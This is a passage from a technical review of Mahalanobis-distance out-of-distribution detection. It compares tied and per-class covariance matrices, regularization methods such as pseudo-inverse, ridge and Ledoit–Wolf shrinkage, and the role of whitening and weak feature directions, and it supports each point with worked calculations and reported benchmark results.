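| Full | 90.6 / 93.5 | 79.2 / 81.2 | 70.7 / 86.3 |
| Diagonal | 89.1 / 90.9 | 79.2 / 82.9 | 80.6 / 90.9 |
| Coupled diagonal | 88.3 / 90.7 | 78.1 / 79.3 | 81.0 / 90.7 |

The full model did better on CIFAR-10, which has almost ten images per class for each of the 512 features, while the tied model did better on CIFAR-100, where that ratio is about one. On ImageNet, where the ratio is about 1.7, the full model did much worse than the tied one despite the common prior. Its classification accuracy also fell from 80.4% to 76.8%.

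Linderman and colleagues attribute the ImageNet failure to overfitting and suspect that a single $\nu_0$ is too simple for so many features. If classes differ strongly in some directions and hardly in others, one value cannot suit both. When the researchers reduced the features with PCA, the full model's detection stopped improving beyond 128 dimensions.

The diagonal models avoid most of this noise. With 1,280 images, a single variance estimate is typically off by about 4%. Errors are much larger when the method estimates the covariances between all 768 directions and inverts the matrix.

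Their advantage was still limited to near-OOD images on ImageNet. The coupled model beat the tied one by 1.7 points on those images but lost by 2.0 points on far-OOD images. The advantage also depended on the rotation, since the diagonal model's near-OOD result fell to 79.2% on the original feature axes, no better than the tied model's. Linderman and colleagues did not normalize feature lengths. Normalization removes some of the same differences in size, so the coupled model may help less on normalized features.

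### Choosing for a particular dataset

The main quantity to check is the number of images in the smallest classes divided by the number of features after any dimension reduction. The inverse-covariance formula gives a rough scale for the noise. The average inverse is about twice as large as it should be at two images per feature, about 25% too large at five, and about 11% too large at ten. The boundary of ten in this table is a rule of thumb based on that formula and the CIFAR-10 result.

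| Images per class for each feature | Class shapes similar | Class shapes clearly different |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Tied | Tied, or reduce the dimension first |
| 1 to 10 | Tied | Tied; also try diagonal matrices if near-OOD inputs matter most |
| More than 10 | Tied | Separate matrices with the log-determinant |

For CIFAR-100, reducing 512 features to 50 raises the ratio of training images per class to features from about one to ten. Such a reduction may not be enough for a long-tailed dataset, because a class with five images cannot provide a reliable covariance matrix even in ten dimensions. A common prior or a tied matrix is then the better choice.

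A builder can measure how much the classes differ in shape by computing the variance-deviation score after deciding on length normalization. To get a noise level that allows for heavy tails, the builder can subtract the class means, shuffle the resulting vectors among the classes and compute the score again. If the real score is close to the shuffled one, using a separate matrix for each class has little to correct. A shared matrix can still work well when the real score is higher, as it did for the augreg vision transformer, which scored 0.05.

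When the table leaves more than one option, the builder can fit each model to part of the ID data and compare the average log-density of the remaining images. If separate matrices give a much higher log-density than a shared matrix does on the images used for fitting, but a lower one on the held-out images, they have overfitted. This comparison needs no OOD images, but it measures only how well each model fits the known classes. If both models fit about equally well, the builder can use altered ID images or classes held out of the network's training to test which one detects the expected shifts better.

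## Making the covariance estimate invertible

A Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, and estimating that inverse reliably requires more data than estimating the variances alone. Pooling the classes increases the number of training vectors, $n$, but $n$ can still be too small. A new chatbot may have five example sentences for each kind of request, and a factory may have 60 photographs of an intact part. Practitioners then use a pseudo-inverse, add a constant to the diagonal, keep only the diagonal, or shrink the matrix towards a simpler one. With very little data, the choice of method can change AUROC by more than 20 percentage points.

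### Why inversion magnifies sampling error

Suppose the true variance in some direction is 1, so that a deviation of 1 should add 1 to the squared distance. If the estimated variance is 0.5, the deviation adds 2. If the estimate is 1.5, it adds 0.67. The two estimates average to the true variance, but the contributions average 1.33. A variance estimate that is right on average therefore still gives squared distances that are too large on average.

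With many features the problem gets worse, because the eigenvectors of an estimated matrix include the directions in which the sample happened to vary least. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, show that the estimated eigenvalues are more spread out than the true ones. The largest are too large and the smallest too small. If every direction has a true variance of 1, and $n$ and $d$ are both large with $n > d$, the estimates fill the range from

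$$\left(1-\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 \quad \text{to} \quad \left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2$$

For Gaussian data with a known mean, the average effect on the distance has an exact formula. The inverse of the estimated matrix averages $\frac{n}{n-d-1}\Sigma^{-1}$, which is the formula used earlier for separate class matrices with slightly different constants because the mean is known. The average squared distance of a fresh ID input is therefore

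$$\mathbb{E}\left[D(z)\right] = \frac{n}{n-d-1}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma\right) = \frac{d\,n}{n-d-1}$$

as long as $n > d+1$. The vectors used to fit the matrix still average exactly $d$. The table shows the gap for $d = 512$.

| Training vectors | Range of estimated variances (true value 1) | Average for fitted inputs | Average for fresh inputs | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 512 | 517 | 1.01 |
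| 5,000 | 0.46 to 1.74 | 512 | 571 | 1.11 |
| 600 | 0.006 to 3.70 | 512 | 3,531 | 6.9 |

The inflation worsens the ranking of inputs because it is uneven. Multiplying every distance by 6.9 would make a threshold set on the training data unusable, but it would leave the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged. With 600 vectors, a few directions with tiny estimated variances dominate the sum. The distances of new ID inputs then vary by about 17% around their average, roughly as much as if the score used only 75 directions, compared with 6% under the true matrix. A shift that raises an input's distance by three standard deviations under the true matrix raises it by only about 1.1 standard deviations under the estimated one.

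Ledoit and Wolf compare estimating a covariance matrix for 100 variables from 200 observations to estimating a single variance from two observations. Their analysis does not assume Gaussian data, and it implies that the error can be larger when the features have heavy tails, as they do in some ImageNet models. Theiler's *The incredible shrinking covariance estimator* describes the same problem in detecting gas plumes and other anomalies, where the plain estimate overfits the background and detection suffers when training samples are few.

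### The pseudo-inverse

If $n \le d$, the estimated variance is zero in some directions and the covariance matrix has no inverse. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse takes the reciprocal of every nonzero eigenvalue and gives the remaining directions a weight of zero. Software can then compute a distance without an error, but the score ignores every direction in which the training data did not vary.

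This is a serious fault in a novelty detector. A new input that deviates from the mean in a direction where the training vectors never varied is probably unusual, yet that deviation adds nothing to its score. With 768 features and 60 training vectors around a single mean, at least 709 directions have zero weight. An input could lie any distance from the mean along these directions and still have a squared Mahalanobis distance of zero.

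The distances of the training vectors also become useless. Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, prove that when $d \ge n-1$, and no training vectors are redundant, every training vector has the same squared distance from the mean:

$$D(z_i) = \frac{(n-1)^2}{n}$$

For 60 training vectors, this squared distance is 58 whatever the data. A mislabelled or corrupted training example therefore gets the same distance as a typical one. With a tied covariance matrix and several classes of equal size, the squared distances from training vectors to their own class means are also all equal.

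More data can make the pseudo-inverse worse before making it better. Suppose 768 features are independent and have equal variances, with a known mean. While $n < d-1$, fresh ID inputs have an average squared distance of

$$\frac{n^2}{d-n-1}$$

This is about 5 for 60 training vectors and about 7,300 for 700. With 5,000 vectors, where an ordinary inverse exists, it drops to 908. *On the Peaking Phenomenon of the Lasso in Model Selection* (2009) notes that the pseudo-inverse is a particularly bad estimate when $n = d$. *The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning* (2016) discusses the explanation, for a related rise in classification error, that the smallest nonzero eigenvalues are hard to estimate but strongly affect the pseudo-inverse.

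Some detectors set a cut-off for the pseudo-inverse. *ReMaD*, for example, uses one to discard weak directions that may contain only noise. The cut-off lets the designer choose which directions to trust, whereas an ordinary pseudo-inverse keeps or drops a direction depending on how many training vectors were available.

### A constant on the diagonal

Adding a constant $\epsilon$ to every diagonal entry, often called a ridge, raises every eigenvalue by $\epsilon$ and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. In the notation of the direction-by-direction formula, the squared distance becomes

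$$D_\epsilon(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i + \epsilon}$$

*Efficient Anomaly Detection via Matrix Sketching* (2018) describes this form as a way to damp the effect of small eigenvalues. Directions with variances far above $\epsilon$ keep almost the same weight, while those with variances far below it all get a weight of about $1/\epsilon$, so the score treats them much like Euclidean distance would. Directions with no estimated variance, which the pseudo-inverse ignores, now count too.

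The constant $\epsilon$ has units of variance, so its effect depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying all the features by 10 multiplies every variance by 100, which can make a previously substantial $\epsilon$ negligible.

Length normalization makes it easy to add too large a ridge. Unit-length vectors have an average squared length of 1, which is the sum of the within-class variances and the average squared length of the class means, so the variances add up to at most 1. With 1,024 features, the mean eigenvalue of the within-class covariance is therefore at most $1/1024$, or about 0.001. A ridge of 0.001 at least doubles the mean eigenvalue and is much larger than the small eigenvalues.

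Suppose the raw feature vectors have length 30, so their average squared length is 900. If half of that comes from variation within classes, the mean eigenvalue is $450/1024$, or 0.44. The same ridge is 0.2% of that and may have almost no effect except in the directions with the least variance. Comparing raw and normalized features with the same ridge therefore also means comparing two very different amounts of regularization.

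DDU uses the first constant $\epsilon$ that lets the code run when added to the diagonal. Ledoit and Wolf's criticism of a related estimator also applies to this rule. A small $\epsilon$ leaves the matrix close to the original, so its inverse still amplifies errors. Expressing $\epsilon$ as a fraction of the mean eigenvalue removes its dependence on the features' units, but the builder still has to choose the fraction.

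### Keeping only the diagonal

Another remedy is to keep each feature's variance and set the covariances between features to zero, which leaves $d$ numbers to estimate instead of $d(d+1)/2$. *MMDCP* (2025), a method for classification and outlier detection, does this because the full matrix is singular when there are more features than samples.

A diagonal matrix cannot detect unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ both have a squared distance of 2 under the diagonal matrix. Under the full matrix, their squared distances are

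$$\frac{2}{1.9} \approx 1.05 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2}{0.1} = 20$$

The features usually rise and fall together, so $(1, -1)$ is very unusual, but the diagonal score does not register this.

A diagonal covariance matrix can also be singular. In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) found that the diagonal score often failed on ResNet features because a ReLU had set some features to zero for every normal image, leaving them with zero variance. Implementers have to drop these features or give them a minimum variance, but dropping them would hide the activations that never occur in normal data.

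### Shrinkage

Shrinkage mixes the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\Sigma_\rho = (1-\rho)\,\hat\Sigma + \rho\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\hat\Sigma}{d}\,I$$

Here $\hat\Sigma$ is the estimated covariance, $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $\mathrm{tr}\,\hat\Sigma/d$ is the mean eigenvalue. The formula moves every eigenvalue the same fraction of the way towards the mean and leaves the eigenvectors and the total variance unchanged.

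For example, if four directions have estimated variances of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0, their mean is 2.775. With $\rho = 0.1$, each variance becomes 90% of its old value plus 0.2775, which gives 9.28, 1.18, 0.37 and 0.28. The next table shows how much a deviation of 1 in each direction adds to the squared distance.

| Estimated variance | Pseudo-inverse | Ridge of 0.01 | Shrinkage with $\rho = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
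| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 3.6 |

The last direction has no influence on the score under the pseudo-inverse, but it dominates the score under the small ridge. Shrinkage gives it a slightly smaller variance than the direction above it, which is plausible if the variance estimate of zero came from a small sample.

Shrinkage is closely related to a ridge. Taking out the factor $1-\rho$ leaves

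$$\hat\Sigma + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\hat\Sigma}{d}\,I$$

With a tied matrix, the common factor does not affect the ranking of inputs, so $\rho = 0.1$ gives the same AUROC as a ridge of 11% of the mean eigenvalue. Writing it this way has the advantage that the added constant adjusts automatically to the scale of the features.

### How Ledoit and Wolf choose the amount

Ledoit and Wolf choose $\rho$ to minimize the expected squared error of the covariance matrix. They measure the size of a matrix $A$ by $\|A\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(AA^\top)/d$, the sum of its squared entries divided by $d$. Let $m$ be the mean of the true eigenvalues. Two quantities then matter:

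$$\alpha^2 = \|\Sigma - mI\|^2, \qquad \beta^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\Sigma - \Sigma\|^2$$

The first, $\alpha^2$, measures how far the true matrix is from having equal variances in all directions. The second, $\beta^2$, is the sampling error. Mixing $\hat\Sigma$ with $mI$ gives an expected squared error of

$$\rho^2\alpha^2 + (1-\rho)^2\beta^2$$

The $\rho^2\alpha^2$ term is the bias from assuming equal variances, and the $(1-\rho)^2\beta^2$ term is the remaining noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives

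$$\rho^* = \frac{\beta^2}{\alpha^2 + \beta^2}$$

This formula needs the true covariance, so Ledoit and Wolf estimate its parts from the data. For mean-centred vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the matrix $\hat\Sigma$ is the average of the $n$ matrices $x_k x_k^\top$. If these differ greatly from one another, their average must be uncertain. The estimates are

$$\hat\beta^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left\|x_k x_k^\top - \hat\Sigma\right\|^2, \qquad \hat\delta^2 = \left\|\hat\Sigma - \hat m I\right\|^2$$

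where $\hat m$ is the mean estimated eigenvalue and $\hat\delta^2$ estimates $\alpha^2 + \beta^2$. The chosen $\rho$ is $\hat\beta^2/\hat\delta^2$, capped at 1. Computing it takes no OOD data and no search over settings.

$\beta^2$ is roughly $m^2 d/n$, so $\rho$ depends on both the ratio of features to training vectors and the spread of the eigenvalues. More data moves $\rho$ towards zero. A wider spread of eigenvalues also lowers $\rho$, because equal variances are then a poor guess. Shrinkage reduces the expected error of the covariance estimate by the fraction $\rho$, so if the chosen $\rho$ is 0.02, the error falls by only 2%.

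### Accurate covariances and accurate distances

A small improvement in the covariance estimate can greatly improve its inverse, because squared error depends mostly on large variances, while the distance gives most weight to small ones. Misjudging a variance of 40 by 10% adds 16 to the sum of squared errors. Mistaking a variance of 0.3 for almost zero adds only about 0.09, but it can make the distance become extremely large.

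In the ResNet example, nine of 512 directions held about 70% of the variance. Suppose those nine share that variance equally, the other 503 share the rest equally, the features are Gaussian, and there are 600 training vectors. With the mean eigenvalue set to 1, each of the 503 weak directions has a true variance of 0.31. The smallest estimates are about 0.002, so the distance gives those directions about 170 times too much weight. The Ledoit–Wolf formula selects a $\rho$ of about 0.03, which raises the smallest estimates to 0.034, but those directions still get about nine times too much weight. Shrinkage removes most of the excess weight here, but a larger $\rho$ would probably suit the distance better.

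In *Optimal Recovery of Mahalanobis Distance in High Dimension*, Gavish, Talmon and colleagues (2019) measure an estimate by the largest error it can cause in the squared distance of any point one unit from the mean. They assume that the real variation lies in a few directions and that white measurement noise is added in every direction. The usual approach subtracts the noise variance from each estimated eigenvalue before inverting, which corrects too little when $n$ and $d$ are similar. For example, with twice as many vectors as features and a noise variance of 1, a direction with a true signal variance of 2 has an estimated eigenvalue of 3.75. Subtracting 1 gives a weight of $1/2.75$, or 0.36, while Gavish and colleagues' formula recovers the correct weight of 0.5.

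Their rule gives zero weight to every direction whose eigenvalue could come from noise alone, and they prove that no estimator of this kind can recover a signal below a certain strength. Shrinkage treats weak directions in the opposite way because it rests on a different assumption about noise. In measurements of a physical system, a small deviation in an empty direction is probably instrument error. A network's activations are exact, so such a deviation can be real evidence that the input is unusual.

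Even a perfect inverse would not determine which amount of regularization detects best. In radar, *Optimal Design of the Adaptive Normalized Matched Filter Detector* (2015) chooses $\rho$ to maximize the probability of detection at a fixed false alarm rate, but OOD detection has no single known signal to optimize for. *Adaptable High-Dimensional Change Point Detection via Ridge Regularization* (2026) studies the related problem of detecting when the mean of a data stream changes. It shows that the best ridge may be small, moderate or large, depending on how the unknown change aligns with the covariance. Strong regularization suits shifts along high-variance directions because it reduces the noise from low-variance ones, while mild regularization suits shifts along low-variance directions if there is enough data to estimate them.

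### Five or ten examples per class

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) give the clearest comparison of these remedies in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*. They tried to recognize requests that match none of the intents (kinds of request) a chatbot handles. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 768 features in its last hidden layer, on five or ten sentences per intent.

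First, they tested whether the covariance was the weak point. They fine-tuned networks on five sentences per intent from ROSTD, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant, and varied only the number of sentences used to estimate the covariance. Increasing that number from 60 to about 30,000 raised AUROC from 85.0% to 98.9% and lowered FPR95 from 75.4% to 4.9%. A network trained on the full dataset reached an AUROC of 99.8%, so five sentences per intent were nearly enough to learn useful features.

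Part of the gain may be because most sentences in the larger set were new to the network. The network had trained on the 60 sentences, and fine-tuning tends to pull training examples close together, so the larger set would also better show how new inputs vary.

Talur and colleagues then compared four estimators using only the few-shot data. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over 20 random draws of the training sentences. The plain estimate uses a pseudo-inverse where necessary, and the fixed shrinkage uses $\rho = 0.1$.

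| Dataset | Training sentences | Sentences per feature | Plain estimate | Diagonal | Fixed shrinkage | Ledoit–Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad intents | 15 | 0.02 | 71.4 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 0.03 | 76.6 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| ROSTD, 3 broad intents | 30 | 0.04 | 87.2 | 96.0 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| SNIPS | 50 | 0.07 | 85.3 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 0.08 | 85.1 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
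| ROSTD | 120 | 0.16 | 94.4 | 96.8 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 0.98 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| CLINC150 | 1,500 | 1.95 | 96.1 | 95.7 | 96.1 | 96.0 |

Shrinkage added 23.5 points with 15 sentences and nothing with 1,500. The datasets also differ in difficulty and number of intents, but Talur and colleagues found the same trend within CLINC150. With ten sentences per intent, shrinkage was far better than the plain estimate when the chatbot had only a few intents, and the gap closed as the number of intents grew.

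Fixed shrinkage and Ledoit–Wolf never differed by more than 0.1 points. Using some shrinkage mattered in these tests, but the exact amount hardly did. The diagonal matrix was almost as good, perhaps because such small samples contain little reliable information about correlations.

The results do not show the peak that theory predicts for the pseudo-inverse. With 750 sentences, close to the number of features, the plain estimate was only half a point behind. When Talur and colleagues varied the size of the covariance sample on ROSTD, AUROC rose sharply up to 400 sentences and slowly after that. The calculation with 768 equal variances is a worst case, because fine-tuned features probably vary in far fewer directions. Talur and colleagues' covariance formula also subtracts the overall mean instead of each intent's mean, so the matrix includes the spread between intents.

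### Pretrained features and factory defects

Rippel and colleagues used shrinkage for a different task, finding defects in photographs of industrial products. Their benchmark, MVTec AD, has 15 categories of objects and textures, with only intact examples for training. They took features from EfficientNet-B4, an image network trained on ImageNet, without fine-tuning it. They fitted one Gaussian per category, using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage because some categories have fewer images than features.

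At the seventh of the network's nine levels, the full covariance reached an AUROC of 96.7%, compared with 85.1% for the diagonal matrix and 82.9% for plain Euclidean distance. Modeling correlations between features therefore added almost 12 points, far more than in the chatbot tests. A defect may disrupt the usual relationships between activations while leaving each one within its normal range.

This comparison shows that the correlations are useful, and shrinkage made it possible to include them. It does not measure how much shrinkage adds, because Rippel and colleagues did not compare the shrunk estimate with a full covariance matrix without shrinkage.

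Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2021), in *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the same detector in 73 experiments and remarked that shrinkage had limited impact on its overall performance. The amount of data largely explains the apparent contradiction with the chatbot results. The seventh level of EfficientNet-B4 has 272 features. The 15 MVTec categories have between 60 and 391 training images, or 0.2 to 1.4 per feature. The other 58 experiments have between 2,500 and 85,524 training images, or at least nine per feature.

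The detector also adds up distances from several levels, and the last level has 1,792 features. The experiments with 2,500 images therefore have 1.4 images per feature. At that ratio, the inflation formula predicts that distances for new images would be 3.5 times too large. But shrinkage showed no benefit in the chatbot tests at a similar ratio of 1.95. If the same holds for images, shrinkage should matter mainly in the MVTec experiments, and averaging over all 73 would hide much of its effect. Running the 15 MVTec categories with and without shrinkage would test this explanation.

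AUROC also understates the problem because it doesn't reflect errors that affect all ID inputs alike. Rippel and colleagues tried to set a threshold from theory. If the features are Gaussian and the covariance is exact, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, which gives the threshold for any false-alarm rate. They aimed for a rate of 0.3% with EfficientNet-B0, a smaller network, but the detector rejected 99.8% of the normal test images despite the shrinkage.

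Adding altered copies of the training images reduced the false alarm rate to 13.5% for EfficientNet-B0 and 44.7% for EfficientNet-B4. Altered copies are not independent photographs, so they cannot fully replace new data. Setting the threshold on held-out ID inputs avoids the problem, because their distances are inflated in the same way as those of new ID inputs.

### Applying shrinkage to a classifier's features

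Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage is a sensible default for a tied covariance matrix. It works at any feature scale, and the amount of shrinkage automatically falls toward zero as the training set grows.

For the tied score, the builder should also subtract the class means from the vectors before passing them to the estimator, which would otherwise subtract only the overall mean. The documentation for scikit-learn, a Python library with an `assume_centered` option, warns that the estimate depends on whether the data are centred.

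With fewer than about two training vectors per feature, the builder can also try several fixed values of $\rho$, such as 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, and compare their AUROCs for separating held-out ID data from simulated shifts. If a $\rho$ much larger than the Ledoit–Wolf value works better across several kinds of shift, the lowest-variance directions probably still have too much influence on the score.

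## Whitening, weak directions and the relative distance

Even when the covariance matrix has a stable inverse, the builder must decide how to treat its low-variance, or weak, directions. The score can keep them at full weight, drop them, or subtract a second distance that cancels the contribution of many of them. Which option detects OOD inputs best depends largely on how those inputs differ from the training data.

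### Mahalanobis distance as Euclidean distance

A whitening matrix $W$ is any matrix with $W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$, such as $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. Multiplying the features by $W$ removes their correlations within classes and gives them variance one in every direction. The squared Euclidean distance between whitened vectors is then

$$\|W(z - \mu_c)\|^2 = (z-\mu_c)^\top W^\top W (z-\mu_c) = D_c(z)$$

In the earlier example with variances of 4 and 0.25, whitening halves the first coordinate and doubles the second. The point $(0, 2)$ moves to $(0, 4)$, whose squared length is 16, the same as its Mahalanobis distance.

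Whitening the features and then fitting the tied score again therefore changes nothing. The same is true of any invertible linear map $A$. The new means are $A\mu_c$, the new covariance is $A\Sigma A^\top$, and $A$ cancels:

$$\left(A(z-\mu_c)\right)^\top \left(A\Sigma A^\top\right)^{-1} A(z-\mu_c) = D_c(z)$$

An experiment in *WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is consistent with this. Their detector whitens ImageNet features and then measures Euclidean distances in two subspaces. Switching to Mahalanobis distances after whitening changed the FPR95 of a ResNet-50 from 49.86% to 49.85%.

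The cancellation fails if a later step depends on the scale of the features. Such steps include adding a ridge, shrinking towards equal variances, dropping directions by variance, normalizing lengths and measuring plain Euclidean distance.

### Which spread to equalize

"Whitening" can refer to several transformations of the features. Each sets a different spread to one, so the Euclidean distance to a class mean measures something different after each transformation.

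| Rescaling | Spread set to one | Euclidean distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| By within-class scatter | Features around their class means | Equals the plain Mahalanobis score |
| By total covariance | All features around the global mean | Gives less weight to directions that separate the classes |
| Per-coordinate standardization | Each feature on its own | Ignores correlations between features |

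The total covariance $\Sigma_0$ is the sum of the within-class covariance $\Sigma$ and the covariance of the class means $\Sigma_B$. Suppose two equally frequent classes have means at $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$ and a within-class variance of 1 in both directions. The total variances are then 10 and 1. An input at the origin is three within-class standard deviations from both class means, so its squared Euclidean distance to each is 9. Whitening by the total covariance reduces this to 0.9, which is less than the squared distance of 1 for an ordinary class member that lies one standard deviation from its mean in the second coordinate.

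Per-coordinate standardization divides each feature by its standard deviation. This does not change an unregularized Mahalanobis score, but it affects shrinkage because high-variance features no longer dominate the mean eigenvalue.

### Whitening and length normalization

The order of whitening and length normalization matters because normalization is not a linear map. With variances of 4 and 0.25, the vectors $(10, 0)$ and $(10, 1)$ are 5.7° apart. Whitening turns them into $(5, 0)$ and $(5, 2)$, which are 21.8° apart. Normalizing after whitening keeps the larger angle, so weak directions have more influence on the unit vectors.

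The order of normalization and whitening also determines which length is discarded. Müller and Hein normalize first, which removes the raw length. Subtracting the global mean, whitening by the total covariance and then normalizing removes the whitened length instead. The square of that length is the Mahalanobis distance from the global mean, so this order discards how far the input lies from the training data. It also undoes the whitening, since the unit vectors no longer have variance one in every direction.

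### Evidence for keeping the weak directions

Kamoi and Kobayashi made the original case for weak directions with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. A simple classifier was 94.1% accurate using only the nine strongest directions, the same as with all 512, but 20.5% accurate using the other 503. For detecting house numbers, however, the 503 weak directions alone gave an AUROC of 94.1%, compared with 88.1% for the nine strong ones and 93.9% for the full distance.

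Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, reached a similar conclusion with medical images. They trained an autoencoder, a small network that compresses each feature vector and then reconstructs it, on ID features. Their score is the Mahalanobis distance of the residual $r = z - \hat z$, where $\hat z$ is the reconstruction. For each direction $u_i$ of the residual covariance, they computed how much larger the OOD residuals were than the ID ones:

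$$\rho_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\left[(u_i^\top r)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[(u_i^\top r)^2\right]}$$

The strong directions held the first 90% of the ID variance. In the remaining weak directions, the average ratio was 1.64 times as large.

That measurement comes from a single pair of datasets, tissue images and breast cell samples from another medical application, which are easy to separate. On the far-OOD sets that include those cell samples, even the unweighted length of the residual had an AUROC of 99.9%. The average over five tests is better evidence, and dividing by the variances raised it from 81.6% to 86.0%. The tied score on normalized features reached 85.3% without an autoencoder, so most of the benefit came from the variance weighting.

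The *MaRS* score did worse on features taken after the network's final layer normalization, which rescales each vector. Di Salvo and colleagues attribute this to a flatter variance spectrum, which leaves fewer clearly weak directions for the score to use.

How much the weak, low-variance directions help depends on the network. Janiak and colleagues tested several ImageNet models by computing the score from only the $K$ strongest directions, then from only the $K$ weakest, for increasing $K$. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k had its lowest FPR95 when the score relied mainly on the weak directions. Some other models came close to their best result with a few strong directions, and others needed most of the directions.

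### Evidence for dropping them

Kamoi and Kobayashi's result can reverse for near-OOD images. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) used a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as the OOD inputs. The OOD images deviated more than the ID images in about 120 strong directions, and the two groups had similar average distances in all the others.

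| AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10 network, house numbers | CIFAR-100 network, CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|
| All directions | 93.9 | 75.0 |
| Strong directions only | 88.1 (9 directions) | 79.7 (76 directions) |
| Weak directions only | 94.1 | Below 75.0 |
| One Gaussian for all classes | 93.9 | 52.9 |

Using 76 directions gives the best result on the OOD data, so 79.7% is an upper limit. House numbers look very different from CIFAR-10 photographs, and the difference lies in directions that the classifier hardly uses. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images look alike and differ mainly in which objects they show. A single Gaussian has no class means, so it detects the difference in appearance but hardly detects the difference in objects.

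*ReMaD* truncates by explained variance, keeping the strongest directions until they account for a set share of the total. The share is 95% if the eigenvalue at that point is at least 1% of the largest, and 99% otherwise. The rule needs no OOD data. In tests on three CLIP-style models with four ID datasets, truncation improved AUROC over the full distance in 22 of 24 comparisons.

The gains averaged 4.1 percentage points on ImageNet and 0.4 on the other three datasets. A likelier explanation than sampling error is that the models were not trained on these classification tasks, so many of their features vary in ways unrelated to the classes. Sampling error cannot explain the larger gain on ImageNet, which has by far the most images for estimating the variances. Truncation also helped less at a strict threshold. On near-OOD images for ImageNet, FPR95 changed by less than one point for every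 model.

### A proof about whitening

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, analyses what happens when the OOD signal lies in strong directions. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the OOD and ID means, and let $s_i$ be the share of $\|\Delta\|^2$ along eigenvector $i$. The separation between the means is

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \sum_i \frac{s_i}{\lambda_i} \ \text{ (Mahalanobis)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\Delta\|^2 \sum_i s_i \ \text{ (Euclidean)}$$

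Direction $i$ contributes a fraction $s_i$ of the Euclidean separation and a fraction $(s_i/\lambda_i)/Z$ of the Mahalanobis separation, where $Z = \sum_j s_j/\lambda_j$. The second fraction is $1/(\lambda_i Z)$ times the first, and this factor grows as $\lambda_i$ shrinks. Any group of the weakest directions therefore contributes at least as large a share of the Mahalanobis separation as of the Euclidean. Balachandran concludes that if the weak directions contain no signal, whitening adds noise without adding separation and so lowers AUROC.

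The proof about shares does not settle when AUROC falls, but a short calculation does for a simple case. Suppose the covariance is known exactly, there are many directions, and the whole shift $\delta$ lies along direction $j$. The separation divided by the standard deviation of the ID scores is

$$\frac{\delta^2/\lambda_j}{\sqrt{2d}} \ \text{ (Mahalanobis)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{2\sum_i \lambda_i^2}} \ \text{ (Euclidean)}$$

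Euclidean distance detects a shift along direction $j$ better than Mahalanobis distance when $\lambda_j$ is larger than the root mean square of all the eigenvalues. For example, with ten variances of 4 and ninety of 0.25, the root mean square is 1.29. The signal-to-noise ratio is then about 3.1 times as high with Euclidean distance if the shift lies in a strong direction, and about 5.1 times as high with Mahalanobis distance if it lies in a weak one. Whitening can therefore hurt even without estimation error.

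Balachandran's measurements fit the condition of the proof, but instead of ordinary features they come from a detector that switches off random sets of attention heads in a transformer and summarizes the model's response in 77 numbers. In four settings, the strongest tenth of the directions contained 86% to 94% of the signal. The weakest tenth contained at most 0.5% of it but contributed 9% to 27% of the Mahalanobis separation.

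Moving gradually from full whitening to Euclidean distance raised AUROC in four of the six settings shown, by up to 0.08, and lowered it in the other two. The plain Mahalanobis score on the model's own features usually beat the 77-number detector. For a sentiment classifier given newsgroup posts, it reached 0.927, compared with 0.908 for the Euclidean version of the 77-number score. These experiments show that the failure can happen, but they give no reason to stop whitening penultimate features.

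### When a direction is worth its noise

A common quantity reconciles most of these results. Janiak and colleagues define the separation in direction $i$ as the average OOD contribution to the squared distance minus the average ID contribution:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[y_i^2] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[y_i^2]}{\lambda_i}$$

If the ID features are Gaussian and the variances are accurate, each direction adds 2 to the variance of the ID scores. A score built from $k$ directions then has a signal-to-noise ratio of

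$$\frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sqrt{2k}}$$

Adding a direction raises this ratio if its $S_i$ is more than about half the average $S_i$ of the directions already in the score. The eigenvalue itself does not appear in this rule, so a weak direction is worth keeping if OOD inputs deviate enough along it relative to its small variance.

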